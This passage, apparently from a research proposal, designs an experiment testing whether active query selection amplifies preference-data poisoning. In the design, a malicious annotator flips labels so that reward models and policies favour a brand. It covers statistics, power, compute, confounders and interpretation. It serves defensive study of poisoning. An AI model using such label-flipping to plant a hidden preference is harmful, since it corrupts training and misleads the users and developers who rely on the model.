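The seed is the unit of analysis. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts measures that model precisely but does not show how much results vary between seeds. For each seed, the laboratory should calculate the rise caused by the flips under each selection rule, then subtract the random arm's rise from the active arm's. Subtracting within each seed removes much of the variation that the arms share, such as the effect of an unusually easy test set.

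A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty in the average difference. Each of 10,000 resamples draws 100 seeds with replacement, keeps each seed's four results together, and recalculates the average difference. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. Uy used this method for differences between paired runs.

To calculate the amplification factor, the laboratory should divide the active arm's average effect by the random arm's within each draw. If it averaged the seeds' separate ratios instead, one seed with a small effect under random selection could dominate the result. Suppose three seeds show effects of 10, 10 and 1 points under random selection and 12 points each under active selection. The average of their ratios is 4.8, but the ratio of their averages is 1.7. If the random arm's average effect is zero or negative in more than about 2.5% of the draws, the laboratory should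 report the difference in points instead of a ratio.

The usual formulas for a reward model's confidence intervals can't replace repeated runs. Zhao and Jun point out that these formulas don't hold when earlier labels influence which queries are chosen.

The bootstrap interval covers only variation between seeds. Zhao and Jun's 50 runs on real preferences used different splits of one dataset with fixed labels, so the spread in their results reflects differences between splits, not between annotators. The laboratory should use at least two datasets and several brands, and report the results for each separately.

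Lee and colleagues summarised their robot experiments with the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it could hide an attack that succeeded completely in one run out of five. Plotting every run avoids this.

Two active rules and two attackers give four main tests, and each test adds to the chance of a false positive. Holm's method controls that chance by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. P-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20 would give two significant results, although the third would have been significant if it were the only test. In Uy's tumour data at the 30% error rate, the bootstrap interval for the extra loss from errors on hard cases was entirely below zero, but the corresponding test was not significant after this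 correction.

The laboratory should fix its plan before seeing any results. A reasonable main outcome is the difference-in-differences in percentage points at 40 flips, with log-odds and the other doses as secondary outcomes. The plan should also state the number of seeds, the smallest difference that would matter and how failed runs will be handled. Uy froze the analysis plan after checking that the right number of runs existed but before looking at their outcomes. Uy acknowledges that registering it publicly would have been stronger.

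### How many runs it takes

Suppose each run gives only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the attacker took control of the policy. The attack succeeds in 30% of runs under random selection and 45% under active selection. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the number of runs in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.30(0.70)+0.45(0.55)\big]}{(0.45-0.30)^2} \approx 160.$$

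This covers only the two corrupted arms. If the clean success rate is 2% under both rules, estimating the difference-in-differences takes about 173 runs in each of the four arms, or 692 in total. At the speeds Oh and colleagues report for online DPO, those runs would take nearly 3,000 GPU-hours for one active rule, one attacker and one dose.

Graded outcomes need far fewer runs than yes-or-no outcomes. A yes-or-no result with a probability near 40% has a standard deviation of about 49 points. If each run instead measures a success rate over many prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, 14 runs in each of the four arms are enough to detect the same 15-point difference. If results from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, pairing runs by seed reduces this to 7 per arm. These formulas slightly underestimate the runs needed when the numbers are this small. With 100 seeds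 and no correlation, the experiment could detect a difference of 5.6 points before correcting for multiple tests.

### From reward models to policies

The experiment would need the least compute if it started with a linear reward head, a layer that scores responses from fixed embeddings (the feature vectors a language model produces for each text). In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the embeddings of 10,000 pairs in 28 seconds without a GPU. Fine-tuning a reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma took 4,755 seconds on a GPU, and at that speed the 41 fits in each run of the proposed experiment would take 54 hours.

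With a linear head, all 2,700 runs are feasible. If the laboratory tries seven regularisation strengths with three-fold cross-validation after each batch, it needs about 2.4 million fits. These take about 34 hours on one processor core, at a twentieth of a second each.

Sun and colleagues used embeddings of 2,048 numbers, almost as many as there are labels in this experiment, so a linear head without regularisation could fit nearly every label, including the false ones. Reducing the embeddings to about 100 principal components, the directions in which the pool varies most, brings the average leverage down to about 0.05. The laboratory should check that the reduced features still reveal the brand, since otherwise the model can't learn to favour it.

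Testing the code first on synthetic data with known parameters is worthwhile. Zhao and Jun built a pool of 60 easy pairs that differ in many directions and 40 hard pairs that all differ in nearly the same one. Near-tie selection concentrated on the hard pairs and left the model's predictions uncertain for many of the easy ones. In such a pool, a flip on an easy pair should have more influence under near-tie selection than under random selection. If the code doesn't reproduce this, it probably contains a mistake.

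Best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the response the reward model scores highest out of $N$, gives a first idea of how a policy would change. Sun, Shen and Ton used it for over 12,000 runs because training a policy for each would have taken too much compute. A larger $N$ exploits the reward model's errors more. Picking the best of 8 changes the distribution of responses by about 1.2 nats of KL divergence, and picking the best of 500 by about 5. If the amplification factor rises between the two, over-optimisation may be increasing it, although a change in the baseline could have the same effect.

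Sun and colleagues found that reward models built on frozen embeddings matched fine-tuned ones on harmlessness but fell behind the Gemma model on helpfulness. A fine-tuned model can also memorise false labels that a linear head would average out. The laboratory should therefore repeat the conditions with the largest and smallest amplification factors, and their corresponding random arms, using a few fine-tuned reward models and policies.

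Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline would keep the compute for this experiment manageable. An ensemble of small networks selects the pairs, and the researchers train the policy and a separate reward model once per run, after collection has finished, instead of after every batch. They treat differences below 0.8 points on their policy benchmarks, and below 2 points on their reward-model benchmark, as too small to be significant. A difference-in-differences combines four noisy scores, so it needs a wider margin.

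Online DPO is riskier to test with only a few runs because single runs can collapse. A drop in answer length gives an early warning. In the collapse that Oh and colleagues describe, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. The main analysis should include collapsed runs, because an attack may have caused the collapse, and a second analysis should leave them out.

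### Confounders and remedies

| Confounder | How it could mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation tuned once for all arms | Strong regularisation weakens flips, and the right strength differs between datasets | Tune it again in each arm at each budget, using only the labels acquired there, as Uy did |
| Unequal clean accuracy | One arm may resist the attack because it has learned more, or less, about everything | Subtract each rule's clean run, then repeat at budgets that give equal clean accuracy |
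| The same judge labels and scores | The score rewards agreement with the judge's own errors | Count brand mentions directly and score quality with judges that supplied no labels |
| Several labels per pair | Honest votes can overrule a false one | Use one label per pair, then test repeated labels as a separate condition |
| The selecting model is also the one tested | The rule may favour pairs that suit that particular model | Train a new model on the collected labels, as Melikidze and colleagues did |
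| The preferred response always comes first | A rule that uses the sign of the score gap can exploit the order | Randomise the order before selection |

Zhao and Jun's data had this last property because they subtracted the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. One of the methods they compared with their own used the sign of the predicted gap. Near-tie and D-optimal selection ignore that sign, so the order of subtraction doesn't affect which pairs they choose.

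Repeated labels should be tested as a separate condition because they protect some pairs much better than others. Suppose three annotators vote on each pair and one of them is malicious. The attacker wins the vote about 10% of the time on pairs where each honest annotator chooses the right answer 95% of the time, but 75% of the time on pairs where each is equally likely to choose either answer. Majority voting could therefore make near-tie selection look worse relative to random selection, even if the two were equally vulnerable with single labels.

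Tuning the regularisation separately doesn't remove the attacker's influence on it, because false labels also affect the cross-validation. A real developer would face the same problem, so the main result should include this influence. Repeating the experiment with the regularisation strengths chosen in the clean runs would measure how much of the effect comes from tuning.

### What the results would mean

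| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Factor above 1 in both the live and replay arms | Flips do more harm on the pairs the rule selects | Limit the influence of single labels |
| Factor above 1 live, but about 1 in replay | Early flips redirect later queries | Mix in random queries, or delay updates to the selecting model |
| Factor about 1 with a fixed number of flips, but more total harm without a quota | The rule gives the attacker more pairs to lie about | Limit how many pairs on one topic each annotator receives |
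| Factor below 1 | Each flip does less harm under active selection, perhaps because honest labels on similar pairs outvote it | Check for saturation, then check whether greater exposure cancels the benefit |
| Factor below 1 for near-ties and above 1 for D-optimal selection, or the reverse | The effect belongs to the rule, not to active selection in general | Test the exact rule the developer intends to use |
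| About 1 for random flips, but above 1 for chosen flips | The typical pair is no more sensitive, but the rule supplies a few very influential ones | Screen or relabel the pairs with the most influence |
| Above 1 for random flips, but about 1 for chosen flips | A skilled attacker finds enough sensitive pairs under either rule | Don't rely on random selection as a defence |
| Above 1 in percentage points, but about 1 in log-odds | Much of the difference may come from the clean success rates | Report all four rates |
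| Above 1 in the reward model, but about 1 in the policy | Policy training didn't pick up the extra error, or both policies are near the ceiling | Repeat with a different KL penalty and a lower dose |
| About 1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 | Any amplification is small for this rule, attack and dataset | Test other targets before generalising |
| About 1, with an interval from 0.3 to 4 | The experiment can't distinguish protection from strong amplification | Add seeds or use a more precise outcome |
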